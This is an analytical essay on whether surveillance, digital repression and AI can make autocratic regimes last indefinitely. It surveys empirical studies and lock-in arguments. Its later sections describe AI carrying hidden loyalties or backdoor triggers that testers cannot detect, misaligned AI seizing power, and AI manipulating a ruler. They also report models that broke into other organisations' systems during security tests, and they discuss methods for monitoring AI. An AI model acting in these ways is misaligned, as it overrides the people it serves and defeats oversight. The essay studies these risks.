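Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023) write in *How Authoritarianism Transforms* that an autocrat wants to know what people are planning and to influence what they do and believe. Repression makes it harder to know what people are planning, because frightened people keep their opinions to themselves. Phones and social media partly solve this problem by recording whom people talk to, where they go and what they read. Software can also filter text and images that human censors once had to check, and governments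 can flood social media with misleading posts.

Rulers can use the same tools to watch their own officials. Chinese censors often leave up complaints about local corruption on Weibo, a social media site, which lets the central government spot local officials who are doing badly. Egorov and Sonin's model of rulers and their ministers suggests that a ruler who can read his ministers' messages may also be able to appoint competent ones with less risk of betrayal.

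In *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, Dragu and Lupu use a game-theory model to argue that these technologies help autocrats mainly by stopping an opposition from forming. Their example is Egypt, where activists who had organised partly on social media helped bring down Hosni Mubarak in 2011. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government has since built up internet surveillance and has faced no comparable movement. But surveillance may have deterred people less than the security forces' killing of at least 800 protesters in one day in August 2013, weeks after Sisi, then head of the army, removed the elected president.

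Researchers disagree about whether digital repression makes autocracies less violent. Dragu and Lupu suggest that it may partly explain a worldwide decline in torture and political killings, since governments use most violence against crowds that have already gathered. Frantz and colleagues found that both tended to increase when a regime increased its digital repression. They think surveillance helps the police decide whom to attack. In Egypt, the government put spyware on dissidents' phones and arrested at least 33 people with its help. Both views could be right if governments use less violence against crowds and more against the people surveillance identifies.

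The Stasi's record suggests that surveillance cannot keep a government in power without people who are willing to arrest or shoot its opponents. The Stasi had informants throughout the East German opposition in 1989, yet the weekly marches in Leipzig grew from several thousand people to several hundred thousand in about six weeks. The country's leaders knew about the marches, but the police held back when about 70,000 people turned out on 9 October, and Moscow would not send troops.

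### Forty-one collapses

Frantz and colleagues tested the effects of digital repression in autocracies from 2001 to 2017. Their index combines experts' ratings of how much each government censored social media, monitored it, shut it down, shut down the internet, filtered websites, and replaced independent social media with platforms that the government or its agents control. A one-unit difference on the index is large, slightly more than the standard deviation.

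The typical autocracy had a 58% chance of facing at least one anti-government protest of 50 people or more in a given year. When a regime's digital repression rose by one unit, its chance of such a protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, and a measure of how many protests it faced fell by about 6 to 10%. These estimates compare each regime with itself over time and control for changes in its population, its technical capacity and its leader's time in office.

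The main example, Cambodia, is less convincing than the statistics. Mass protests followed a fraudulent election there in 2013, and the number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. The government blocked Facebook for a time in 2013, but it set up a team to monitor the internet only in late 2014 and passed a law giving itself power over telecoms companies only in late 2015. The protests had begun to fade before the team or the law existed, by July 2014, when the opposition agreed to end its boycott of parliament. The police had also used a lot of ordinary force.

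The evidence on survival is weaker. During the period, 41 regimes collapsed, a hazard of about 3.7% a year. When Frantz and colleagues compared different regimes, each additional unit of digital repression was associated with a hazard about 1.3 percentage points lower. If surveillance caused this difference, cutting the hazard from 3.7% to 2.4% would raise a regime's average life from 27 years to about 42. But the result was not statistically significant under other common statistical methods. When they compared each regime with itself over time, the effect was close to zero and again not significant.

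Comparing a regime with itself over time is a better guide to cause and effect than comparing different regimes, because it removes lasting differences such as oil, geography or a strong ruling party. Suppose an oil-rich monarchy has heavy surveillance and a hazard of 1%, while a poor military regime has little surveillance and a hazard of 8%. Comparing the two makes surveillance look very effective, even if the monarchy is safer because oil pays for generous public salaries as well as surveillance software. If the monarchy then doubles its surveillance and its hazard stays at 1%, surveillance probably wasn't what kept it safe. Frantz and colleagues controlled for income and some types of regime when they compared different countries, but they couldn't control for every difference.

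Surveillance could still help regimes survive even if its estimated effect is near zero, because rulers may buy more of it when they feel threatened. If a new threat raises a regime's hazard from 4% to 6% and extra surveillance brings it back down to 4%, the data will show more surveillance and no change in hazard.

The small number of collapses also makes it hard to rule out chance. If half of the yearly observations had one more unit of digital repression than the other half, and this lowered the hazard by 1.3 points, one would expect about 17 collapses in the more repressive half and 24 in the other. A gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time even if digital repression had no effect.

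The fall in protest seems too small to make regimes last much longer. A drop of 5 percentage points from 58% makes protest about 9% less likely. Uprisings cause only about a quarter of regime collapses, so if those uprisings also became about 9% rarer, the risk of collapse would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. The effect would be larger if surveillance were especially good at stopping the few protests that grow big enough to threaten a government.

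Some regimes fell despite heavy digital repression. Frantz and colleagues ranked about 90 autocracies by their average digital repression scores. Tunisia's regime had the third-highest score, above China's, and protesters overthrew it in 2011. The regimes of Sudan, Bangladesh and Syria were all in the top 20. Sudan's ruler fell in 2019 and the other two fell in 2024, after the data end. Among the low scorers, protesters forced out Armenia's ruling party in 2018, but the regime in Belarus survived enormous protests in 2020.

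### Facial recognition in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman matched Chinese local governments' contracts for facial recognition with records of local unrest since the early 2010s. They found that the authorities bought more of the technology after protests.

The places that bought the most facial recognition were also the most restless, so it is hard to tell whether the purchases worked. Beraja and his colleagues dealt with this by using the weather, because people are more likely to protest when it is good. In places that had already bought more facial recognition, good weather led to a smaller increase in unrest. Since the local police do not control the weather, this is fairly good evidence that the technology suppressed protest.

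The purchases also helped the firms that won the contracts, which went on to develop more new software, including products for private customers, and were more likely to export. If this is right, a regime that buys AI to control its people may also be funding better AI that it can buy later.

The study is about local protest, though, and most protests in China are small and aimed at local officials. A government can have fewer of these without becoming safer from a split among its leaders. Surveillance also failed to prevent the protests of November 2022, when people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's strict Covid rules. The police used phone data to trace some protesters, but the government dropped most of the rules within weeks. The rules were already failing to contain the virus, so the protests may have played only a small part in that decision.

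### What Huawei's customers did with its equipment

In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter studied what happened when other countries acquired Chinese technology. They used records of 153 projects by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. The projects were worth about $1.6 billion and ranged from phone networks to camera systems for the police. They estimated what would have happened in each recipient country without the equipment, using data from countries that had not received it.

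In autocracies, website filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring all increased by between 20% and 25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10% of the gap. The effects took a year or two to appear and then lasted or grew slightly.

The equipment had no clear effect in democracies, so it seems to increase repression only where nobody can stop the government from misusing it. In Uganda, according to press reports that Huawei denied, its engineers helped the police spy on the phone of Bobi Wine, a singer who had become President Yoweri Museveni's leading opponent. In Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects, the president set up a unit that collected citizens' confidential data. Prosecutors raided his offices in 2020, and he closed the unit. Democracies with active civil society groups, working courts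 and free media were less likely than other democracies to use the equipment for repression.

Carter and Carter found that wider internet access did not have the same effect, which suggests that new phone networks in general do not produce it. Chinese aid and weapons did not have the effect either, so the experts who rated these countries probably did not simply assume that Chinese involvement meant repression. The results also held with ratings from a different organisation. But Huawei's contracts are often secret, so Carter and Carter could not tell which projects included surveillance equipment and which only trained students.

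The study measures repression rather than survival, and a government can become more repressive without becoming more likely to stay in power. Tunisia was among the main recipients under Ben Ali, who fell from power in 2011. In Zambia, the security forces under President Edward Lungu reportedly used Huawei's technology to intercept journalists' messages, but Lungu lost the 2021 election and left office.

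### More revolutions in the internet era

Wilson (2017), in *Information and Revolution*, found that revolutions in autocracies became more common as the internet spread. He counted about one revolution for every 51 years that a country spent under autocracy between 1971 and 1999, and one for every 22 between 2000 and 2013, which means the yearly risk rose from about 2% to 4.5%. If digital tools helped rulers more than their opponents, one might expect revolutions to have become rarer.

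The size of this increase depends on what counts as a revolution. Wilson counted 34 between 2000 and 2013. QoG's *Regime Failure*, a guide to the dataset that Frantz and colleagues used, lists popular uprisings as a separate category. Only nine or ten regimes in that dataset fell that way between 2001 and 2017, so Wilson's revolutions must include many events that it classifies differently. The hazard from all causes fell slightly.

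The timing is also weak evidence that the internet caused the increase. Only a few per cent of Georgians were online when protesters forced out their president in 2003. The Arab uprisings of 2011 spread from one country to the next, so they are closer to one event than to several independent ones.

Wilson's explanation is that the internet helps whichever side uses it better. It makes protests easier to organise, but a technically skilled government can use it to watch people and to deal with complaints before they become dangerous. V-Dem's *Information and Revolution* (2017), a policy brief on his paper, reports that only five of 26 changes of autocratic regime between 2000 and 2013 happened where the government's technical skills were relatively high. Two of the five were in Tunisia and Egypt, the best-known uprisings of the period. The brief's total does not match Wilson's 34 revolutions,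 which is another reason to treat the exact rates with caution. Technically skilled governments probably also have more money and better-run police, and these could be what protects them.

A similar problem affects any comparison between countries with and without the internet. Rød and Weidmann, in *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, found that autocracies with tighter control over information were more likely to introduce the internet. They found no effect of the internet on moves towards democracy. If the autocracies that were best at controlling information adopted the internet first, it would appear to have made them stable even if it had no effect.

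### The cost of cutting people off

Digital repression can hurt the people a regime depends on. *The political economy of digital authoritarianism* (Conduit, 2025) describes how this happened in Iran. After mass protests began in September 2022, the government cut off the internet 18 times by the end of the year and 34 times in 2023, mostly in particular cities or at certain hours. RighTel, a mobile phone company with close ties to the regime, lost half its data traffic. Its chief executive asked the government for compensation in an open letter, and leaked letters show that other phone companies also asked for compensation. By one estimate, the shutdowns and the blocking of Instagram cost the economy $1.6 billion over 17 months.

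The government had tried to avoid such losses by building a national network that could keep running when officials cut foreign connections. It made Iranian websites half as expensive to use as foreign ones and paid developers to build local apps. Some caught on, including a video site, but a messaging app meant to replace WhatsApp and Telegram attracted only about 2% of social media users in its first year. Many businesses still relied on foreign software, so they could not work during shutdowns.

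Conduit argues that these costs limit how far autocrats can go. The costs may limit shutdowns more than other kinds of digital repression, because cameras and spyware don't block payments. A shutdown also cuts off the online information that the police use to find protesters. But the Iranian government survived the protests and kept using shutdowns the following year, so it evidently thought they were worth the cost.

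Shutdowns have also failed to save governments. Bangladesh's government cut off the internet for several days in July 2024, and protesters overthrew it less than three weeks after the shutdown began. In Nepal, which holds competitive elections, a ban on 26 social media platforms in September 2025 helped set off protests that forced out the prime minister within a week.

### Why older data cannot settle what AI does

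The data that Frantz and colleagues used end in 2017, as do Carter and Carter's records of Huawei projects. Wilson's data end in 2013. At that time, most digital repression consisted of blocking websites, searching for keywords and paying people to read posts.

None of the six items in the index measures AI. A government that employs thousands of human censors could get the same score as one that does the same work with software, although the second depends on far fewer people. *AI-tocracy* measures an AI tool but covers only facial recognition in a single country.

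Language models that can read and summarise private messages became widely available only from late 2022. Earlier software could collect millions of messages but was bad at interpreting them, so people still had to read the ones that mattered. The Stasi had the same difficulty with letters and recorded phone calls. A government that can automate the reading can monitor everyone instead of having to choose targets.

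It will take a long time to learn from counts of fallen regimes whether AI has made autocracies last longer. Between 2001 and 2017, about 2.4 autocracies fell each year. If AI had halved every autocracy's risk of falling from the start of 2024, the expected number of falls by the end of 2026 would be three or four instead of about seven. But even if AI had changed nothing, there would be about a one-in-six chance of four or fewer falls. Researchers could probably learn more, sooner, from more frequent events, such as protests and arrests, if they recorded which governments had started using AI and when.

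## How could AI keep a regime in power indefinitely?

Autocrats already use surveillance to find their opponents, but they still need people to make the arrests. An AI-backed regime would need far fewer people, because AI would do much of the coercive, administrative and economic work that once required human cooperation. No regime has gone that far yet, so the claim that one could last indefinitely rests on predictions about technology rather than on records of how long such regimes have lasted.

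The most detailed version is *AGI and Lock-in*, which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman first posted in 2022. It concerns a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They make three claims about such a world:

1. An institution could store a detailed account of its values and never lose any of it.
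2. It could build AI systems that would very probably keep pursuing those values until something outside stopped them.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and armed it, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

The institution could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democracy or a body that enforces a ban on some weapon.

These claims are about what is feasible, not what is likely, and they rest on two large assumptions. The first is that people learn to build aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues concede that nobody has solved this. They think an institution without rivals probably could, given enough time, because it could use slow and wasteful methods and would not need AI smarter than people. The second is that the institution already has uncontested military and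 economic dominance. A dictator with perfectly loyal AI who rules one country among many meets only the first assumption.

They consider their arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less sure that an AI's goals would never change, because they cannot identify and rule out every possible cause.

### Orders that outlive the ruler

Written orders are easy to preserve, but somebody has to interpret them. Zhu Yuanzhang, the first Ming emperor, left his descendants a book of instructions and forbade them to change a word of it. Soon after his death, one of his sons cited the book to justify the rebellion in which he overthrew the chosen heir.

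A ruler with AGI could leave behind an AI that had spent years learning how he would judge hard cases, or perhaps a working copy of his own brain. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a scenario in which Stalin makes copies of his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with them. Without outside interference, such a regime could have gone on indefinitely. But in *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues note that copies of a person may each pursue their own interests, so Stalin's copies might well have purged one another. The researchers therefore expect purpose-built AI to be more reliable.

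Copying errors are the easiest problem to solve. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1% chance of damage at any given point. An archive that keeps three copies and follows the majority gets that point wrong only if at least two copies are damaged there, which happens about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, that falls to about 0.001%. This works only if damage to one copy does not make damage to another more likely, so the archive should keep its copies far apart.

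An AI stored without errors could still change its mind as it learns about the world. To prevent this, the institution could reload the original version whenever it faced an important decision, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what the American constitution means. Whoever briefed the original version could influence its answer, so *AGI and Lock-in* suggests briefing several copies in different ways and having them compare their conclusions. Other copies could supervise the AI systems that do the daily work and reset those systems often.

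If an argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could keep it away from them. It could even halt philosophy and technology, so that no unfamiliar question ever came up. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could last millions of years on Earth because it could stagnate in this way. But only a regime without serious rivals could safely stagnate, since rivals would keep improving their weapons.

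### Four past sources of instability

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four reasons why governments have not been stable in the past and argues that none of them need apply in the future.

The first is foreign intervention. Hitler's "thousand-year" Reich lasted 12 years because other countries defeated it. Outsiders can also change a regime without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns, but its government began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no outsiders. AI might help create one, but this part of the argument depends mainly on the assumption of dominance.

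Ageing and death force every regime to replace its leaders, and the new ones may want different things. AI could remove this source of change. It might help doctors stop human rulers from ageing. An AI ruler would not age at all, and if it had copies in many places, it would also be very hard to destroy.

New technology can give new values an advantage. Farming let people live in larger groups, which probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Such shifts in values would stop once people had invented everything important. Finnveden and colleagues think they could stop much earlier, because a dominant group with as many loyal AI systems as it wanted would not lose to a weak group whose values happened to suit a new invention. Like the first reason, this one assumes that one group is already dominant.

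The last source is internal rebellion. A regime's own soldiers and officials sometimes overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and loyal AI in their place would do neither. Rebels also sometimes defeat forces that stay loyal. For those cases, Finnveden and colleagues' argument depends on the regime being so much stronger than its subjects that no uprising could succeed.

The last of these and the problem of succession are mostly domestic, so a dictator could use AI against both without ruling the world. He would still have to deal with foreign powers and the technology they invent.

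Bad harvests and epidemics, which weakened the Ming, would matter less to a regime that ran on machines. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying civilisation this century, or about one in a million each year. An institution that faced only that risk, at a constant rate, would last a million years on average. They expect AI to do better, because it could run on nuclear power if an eruption or an asteroid blocked out the sun.

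### A ruler who needs no followers

Replacing soldiers and officials matters most because nearly every theory of decline assumes that the ruler needs them. Ibn Khaldun thought a ruler needed their asabiyya, or group solidarity, above all. A ruler with an aligned AI army could do without it, and would not have to choose between loyal soldiers who might replace him and hired soldiers who might desert. His army would not be weakened by luxury or demand more pay than he could afford.

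An aligned AI army could help keep a regime in power because it would not try to seize power itself. Perhaps the closest historical comparison is Egypt's Mamluks, slave soldiers who were as well trained and as easy to replenish as an AI army would be, but who had ambitions of their own and overthrew the family that owned them.

The ruler could also have highly competent AI ministers without the risk of betrayal that Egorov and Sonin described, if those ministers had no ambitions of their own.

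Popper thought a tyrant's henchmen limited his power, and soldiers who refused to fight helped bring down the Syrian regime in 2024. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a report by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, warns that autonomous weapons would remove this kind of resistance and might let one person control a whole army.

Subjects would lose some of their power too. If AI grew the food and ran the power stations, a strike or a tax revolt would do the regime little damage. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that people could then harm a dominant institution only by actively attacking it.

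To stop such attacks, the regime could assign an AI to watch every person. Finnveden and colleagues put the 2022 cost of renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's at about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, several times the average income in the world. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, it would take between 8 and 26 years to fall 100-fold, which would bring the yearly cost per person down to about $880. The regime could probably manage with much less surveillance, provided it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army. It might also have to stop them from founding a competitor on another planet.

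Forethought suggests that a regime could do without surveillance if it designed its subjects to like it. Most of the population might eventually be AI, and parents or governments might also be able to choose what children want.

The same technology could help someone seize power in the first place. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, point out that a coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse. They describe three ways AI could remove that need. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to him personally. Someone who helps build a government's AI could give it a hidden loyalty. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

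Hidden loyalties would threaten an AI-backed dictator too, because he could lose his whole army at once. A disloyal general has to persuade other officers, any of whom may report him, but a programmer with access to the right system might not have to persuade anyone. The AI might also be loyal to nobody, and a comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a misaligned system could easily take power for itself because plotters who rely on AI have to trust it.

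### What if AI removed only some of the dangers?

A regime that doesn't dominate the world might still use AI to remove some of the ways it could fall. Statisticians call these possible causes competing risks, because a regime can fall only once. Its total hazard is the sum of the hazards from each cause.

In data from Frantz and colleagues, autocracies fell at a rate of 3.8% a year between 2001 and 2017. Coups caused about 9% of these falls, protests 23% and elections 23%, so coups contributed about 0.3 percentage points to the annual rate and protests about 0.9. The table shows what would happen if AI removed these causes and every other risk stayed the same.

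| Causes removed | Yearly hazard | Average life | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 26 years | 2% |
| Coups | 3.5% | 29 years | 3% |
| Coups and protests | 2.6% | 39 years | 7% |
| Coups, protests and lost elections | 1.7% | 58 years | 18% |

An average life of 39 years instead of 26 would matter a great deal to the people living under such a regime, but it is far from lock-in. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, a regime needs a risk of ending of about 0.07% a year. AI would have to remove about 98% of the present risk, including the risk from insurgencies and from rule changes by the ruling group itself.

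If AI removed one risk to a regime, the other risks would probably change. Removing one risk may help less than the arithmetic suggests, because a weak regime that AI saved from a coup might fall to an insurgency the next year, and people who could not protest might take up arms. But removing one risk could also reduce others. Many of the elections that autocrats lost followed mass protests, so stopping the protests might have prevented some of those defeats. AI that replaced the army would also reduce several risks at once.

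The 3.8% figure leaves out foreign invasions, of which there were two clear cases in the period, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. The 41 falls that Frantz and colleagues counted imply about 1,080 years of autocratic rule, so the risk of falling to an invasion was roughly 0.19% a year. If AI removed every other danger, a regime facing that risk would have about a 16% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Two invasions, both led by the United States, are too few for a reliable rate, and a regime with nuclear weapons would surely face a lower one. But the risk of invasion could still make a regime short-lived by the standards of *AGI and Lock-in*, even if its own people posed no threat to it.

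### How likely is a permanent dictatorship?

80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1% over roughly the next century. It defines this as a regime that demands complete obedience from everyone and lasts for millennia or longer. The estimate multiplies three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes such a regime possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group then tries to create one, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. This gives about 0.3%.

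The report describes all three numbers as very uncertain. The last one, the 5% chance that an attempt succeeds, matters most. It is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. If it were 20%, the total would be 1.25%.

The calculation also covers only regimes that gain a decisive advantage over their rivals. Elsewhere in its report, 80,000 Hours suggests that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future through a regime that entrenches itself in one powerful country. The chance that some country suffers a very long dictatorship should therefore be higher than 0.3%, perhaps much higher.

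In an older estimate that 80,000 Hours quotes, Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He would lower this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25% if the number fell to one. These are guesses, but the last estimate is 250 times the second, so he thinks the risk depends heavily on whether other countries survive.

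A newer essay from Forethought estimates that this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty (strictly, the variance) in how good the long-term future will be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This figure is not the probability of a dictatorship, since it also covers outcomes such as a democratic constitution that AI enforced forever.

Forethought argues that a ruler does not need to secure his position forever all at once. He might first make himself safe for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. Forethought calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods kept doubling and a regime had a 90% chance of surviving each one, it would have about a 35% chance of surviving the first ten (0.9¹⁰), which total more than 10,000 years. It would still fall eventually unless its chances also improved from one period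 to the next.

People who have power usually try to keep it, and Forethought gives examples ranging from Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars to Stalin's purges. But the purges also show that trying to keep power doesn't guarantee success. As 80,000 Hours notes, technology might also help resistance movements by making it easier for them to share information.

### How rival states keep an exit open

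A ruler who replaces his generals with AI still faces rival states, which can invade, arm rebels or shelter exiles. Rivals that are visibly richer and freer can also make a regime's supporters lose faith in it, as Caplan thinks happened in the Soviet Union. And rivals force a regime to keep changing, because one that freezes its technology to protect its values will eventually face better weapons.

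A regime could close this exit by conquest. If one country had much better AI than the others, it might be able to defeat them or threaten them until they obeyed. It could then monitor their research to make sure nobody caught up.

A country might also become dominant without fighting. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that AGI would let a country turn output into more workers, which would produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. In the essay's simplest model, a country that starts with output *Y*₀ has, after *t* years, an output of

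*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *k* sets the pace of growth. Suppose that two blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output and grow at 6% and 4% a year. After 10 years the larger one has 69% of the total, and after 15 years it has 86%. Soon afterwards the formula gives it infinite output, so nobody should take it literally for long. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth nearly this much.

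Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded freely with each other, they would be the larger bloc. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and the United States and its allies together already have that. A country or alliance could also get ahead by taking resources in space before anyone else does, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

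The strongest objection is that countries that are behind can copy the leader. Imitating something is usually easier than inventing it, and the leading country's firms would want to sell their AI abroad. German factories might then use American AI to build advanced robots in Germany. Forethought thinks the leader could prevent this only with a large, well-coordinated effort, which might be easier for a small group that had taken power in a coup than for a democracy.

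A comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that spies and defectors work at human speed. If the leader's technology advanced 100 times faster than normal and rivals took two years to copy each invention, the rivals would trail by 200 years of ordinary progress. This argument is weaker if rivals can steal the AI itself, because their research would then speed up too.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, simulated competition between a leading economy and a follower under thousands of assumptions. In some runs, copying and slow investment eroded the lead until the two converged, but in others even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. Profits from using AI could pay for more hardware and widen the gap, even without AI that rapidly improved itself. Followers did much better if they acted while the gap was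 small. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers and work reliably, so it is better at showing what could happen than how likely it is.

Countries might also give up their independence voluntarily. Caplan worries that fear of pandemics, climate change or AI itself could lead governments to create powerful global institutions, which a dictator might later capture. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, raises a related concern about the philosopher William MacAskill's approach to preventing premature lock-in, which would involve creating enough central power to hold back change for a while. Hanson also doubts that any lock-in would be permanent, because he expects even a power that dominated the Earth to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

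Rival states could survive but stop being a threat. Two dictators might sign a treaty to leave each other alone and build AI armies that would refuse to break it. Forethought thinks such treaties could bind countries indefinitely if each side could inspect the other's AI. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another. New weapons have always ended such periods in the past, as cannon did by breaking castle walls, but this might not happen once there were no new weapons to invent. Either way, a dictator could keep his country for ever without conquering others. His neighbours might still be richer and freer, but if he no longer needed human supporters, this would matter much less than it did in the Soviet Union.

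## Could an AI-backed regime still decay, fall or reform?

An AI-backed regime could go wrong from within even if no foreign power threatened it. Its AI might misinform the ruler or stop obeying him, and the few people who controlled the AI might fight over it. Some of these failures would end the regime, but others would only make it govern worse.

### What frightened people leave out

Because frightened people keep their complaints to themselves, some dictators run secret opinion polls or accept petitions to find out what they think. Although AI can read everything people write, the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that it would learn from distorted records. Officials falsify the figures that decide their promotion, and citizens hide their complaints, so AI trained on these records would tend to confirm what the ruler already believed.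 If the police mostly arrest members of one minority, for example, software trained on arrest records will flag more of that minority. The police will then arrest more of them, which will seem to prove the software right. This happens in democracies too, but people there can complain about it in public.

The essay was mostly argument, and Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, later called its claims plausible but said they still needed testing. He thought Eddie Yang had found better evidence. Yang used 10 million Weibo posts and a Chinese social media company's own model for rating how politically sensitive a post was. He found that AI was worse at spotting forbidden content where censorship and repression had been greater. Training it on more censored posts hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which was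 uncensored, improved it considerably. People who expect punishment do not write the posts the AI needs to learn from, which Yang calls the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) writes in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that foreign posts are only a partial substitute for domestic ones, because people inside China use puns and coded phrases that people abroad do not. Human censors still make the final decision in unclear cases. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Talk of "150 years old" surged on Chinese social media before censors suppressed it. One WeChat user then found that his private joke about immortality had never reached his colleague.

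An AI-backed regime could probably do better. Yang's AI learned from what people were willing to post, whereas a system that listened in people's homes would also pick up what they told their friends. Today's language models are much better at working out what an unfamiliar joke means. But people who knew AI was listening at home would be careful there too.

A regime that ruled the whole world would also lose the uncensored foreign posts that made Yang's AI more accurate. A reader of Farrell's article compared this to a joke in which communism conquers the world but the Soviets keep Finland capitalist to find out what goods should cost. Foreign data may become less useful even without conquest. Fortune (2026) reports that American academics found US-built models vulnerable to foreign governments that influence the non-English text used in training.

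Even accurate surveillance produces many false alarms when real plotters are rare. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic.

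That claim seems too strong for a regime with cheap AI investigators. If a second check were equally accurate and made its errors independently of the first, it would cut the 10,000 to about 100. A third would leave about one, and the three together would still catch 97% of the real threats. But AI systems reading the same messages may misunderstand them in the same way.

A ruler could also ask AI for advice that his ministers are afraid to give. An AI adviser has no career or family to protect, so it could report that a harvest had failed. But its makers would have to train it to be frank, and they might be afraid to deliver a machine that contradicted the ruler. Chatbots already tend to flatter their users. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents a model in which AI gives better-informed people more informative and less slanted advice about politics.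 If the same is true of rulers, a dictator who knows little about his country would get worse advice than one who knows it well.

The regime could survive bad information. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that repression can hide a dictator's popularity from his opponents as well as from him. People who cannot tell how many others would join a revolt may stay at home. An AI-backed regime would have even less to fear from misjudging its subjects, because it would not need their cooperation.

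An AI-backed regime could still lose a war. Farrell and colleagues think Putin invaded Ukraine in 2022 partly because he misjudged Ukrainian morale and the strength of his own army. At home, the regime would more likely govern badly but stay in power, perhaps letting a famine last longer.

### AI that disobeys

A permanent regime would need AI that reliably does what the regime intends, and current models are not that reliable. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some of its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests because they pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real.

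The legal scholar Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies to losing control of AI, because the threat of punishment does not influence AI. A general who plots against a dictator risks his life, and this keeps many generals loyal. But a regime can retrain an AI system or restore an earlier version, which it cannot do with a general.

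*AGI and Lock-in* proposes testing AI in simulated crises, but concedes that testers cannot simulate everything. For example, someone could build the product of two enormous secret prime numbers into an AI system. The system could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the two primes, which it could check by multiplying them. Testers could not work out the primes from the product, so they would never see what the system did next.

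Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising AI closely whenever it meets an input that testers could not have produced. They also suggest reading its internal computations for signs of a hidden plan. They think it more likely than not that a regime could develop AI transparent enough for this if it were willing to pay for it.

A human army rarely mutinies all at once, but an AI army might. Suppose each of a million AI officers has a one-in-a-million chance of turning on the regime in a given year. If their failures are independent, about one officer rebels each year and the others can easily stop it. If they are all copies of one model, the same bug might turn all of them together. The regime would then last a million years on average, or only a thousand if the yearly risk were one in a thousand. The regime could have several unrelated models watch each other, but an army divided this way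 could also end up fighting itself.

In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says that dictatorships are far more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by AI, because the AI might have to manipulate only one person. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court and state governors.

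If the AI merely malfunctioned, people might be able to overthrow the regime, as they can when human soldiers desert. But if the AI took power for itself, the dictator would lose his position and his subjects would gain nothing unless the AI treated them better. They could not vote it out, and it might be even harder to remove than he was. Unreliable AI is therefore a good reason to doubt that any particular dictator could rule forever, but not to expect better government after him.

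### Quarrels over who commands the AI

Somebody has to tell the AI what to do, and the people who build, operate or instruct it could become a new elite and use it for their own purposes. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that in 2022, after a banking scandal in the Chinese province of Henan, local officials reportedly stopped depositors from travelling to a protest by switching their Covid health codes to red.

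A regime could try to prevent such abuse by dividing control. Suppose an AI army obeys any order that three of five keyholders approve. No keyholder can stage a coup alone, but any three can agree to remove the other two. There are ten possible groups of three, and each keyholder would have good reason to spend much of his time making sure that three of the others don't unite against him.

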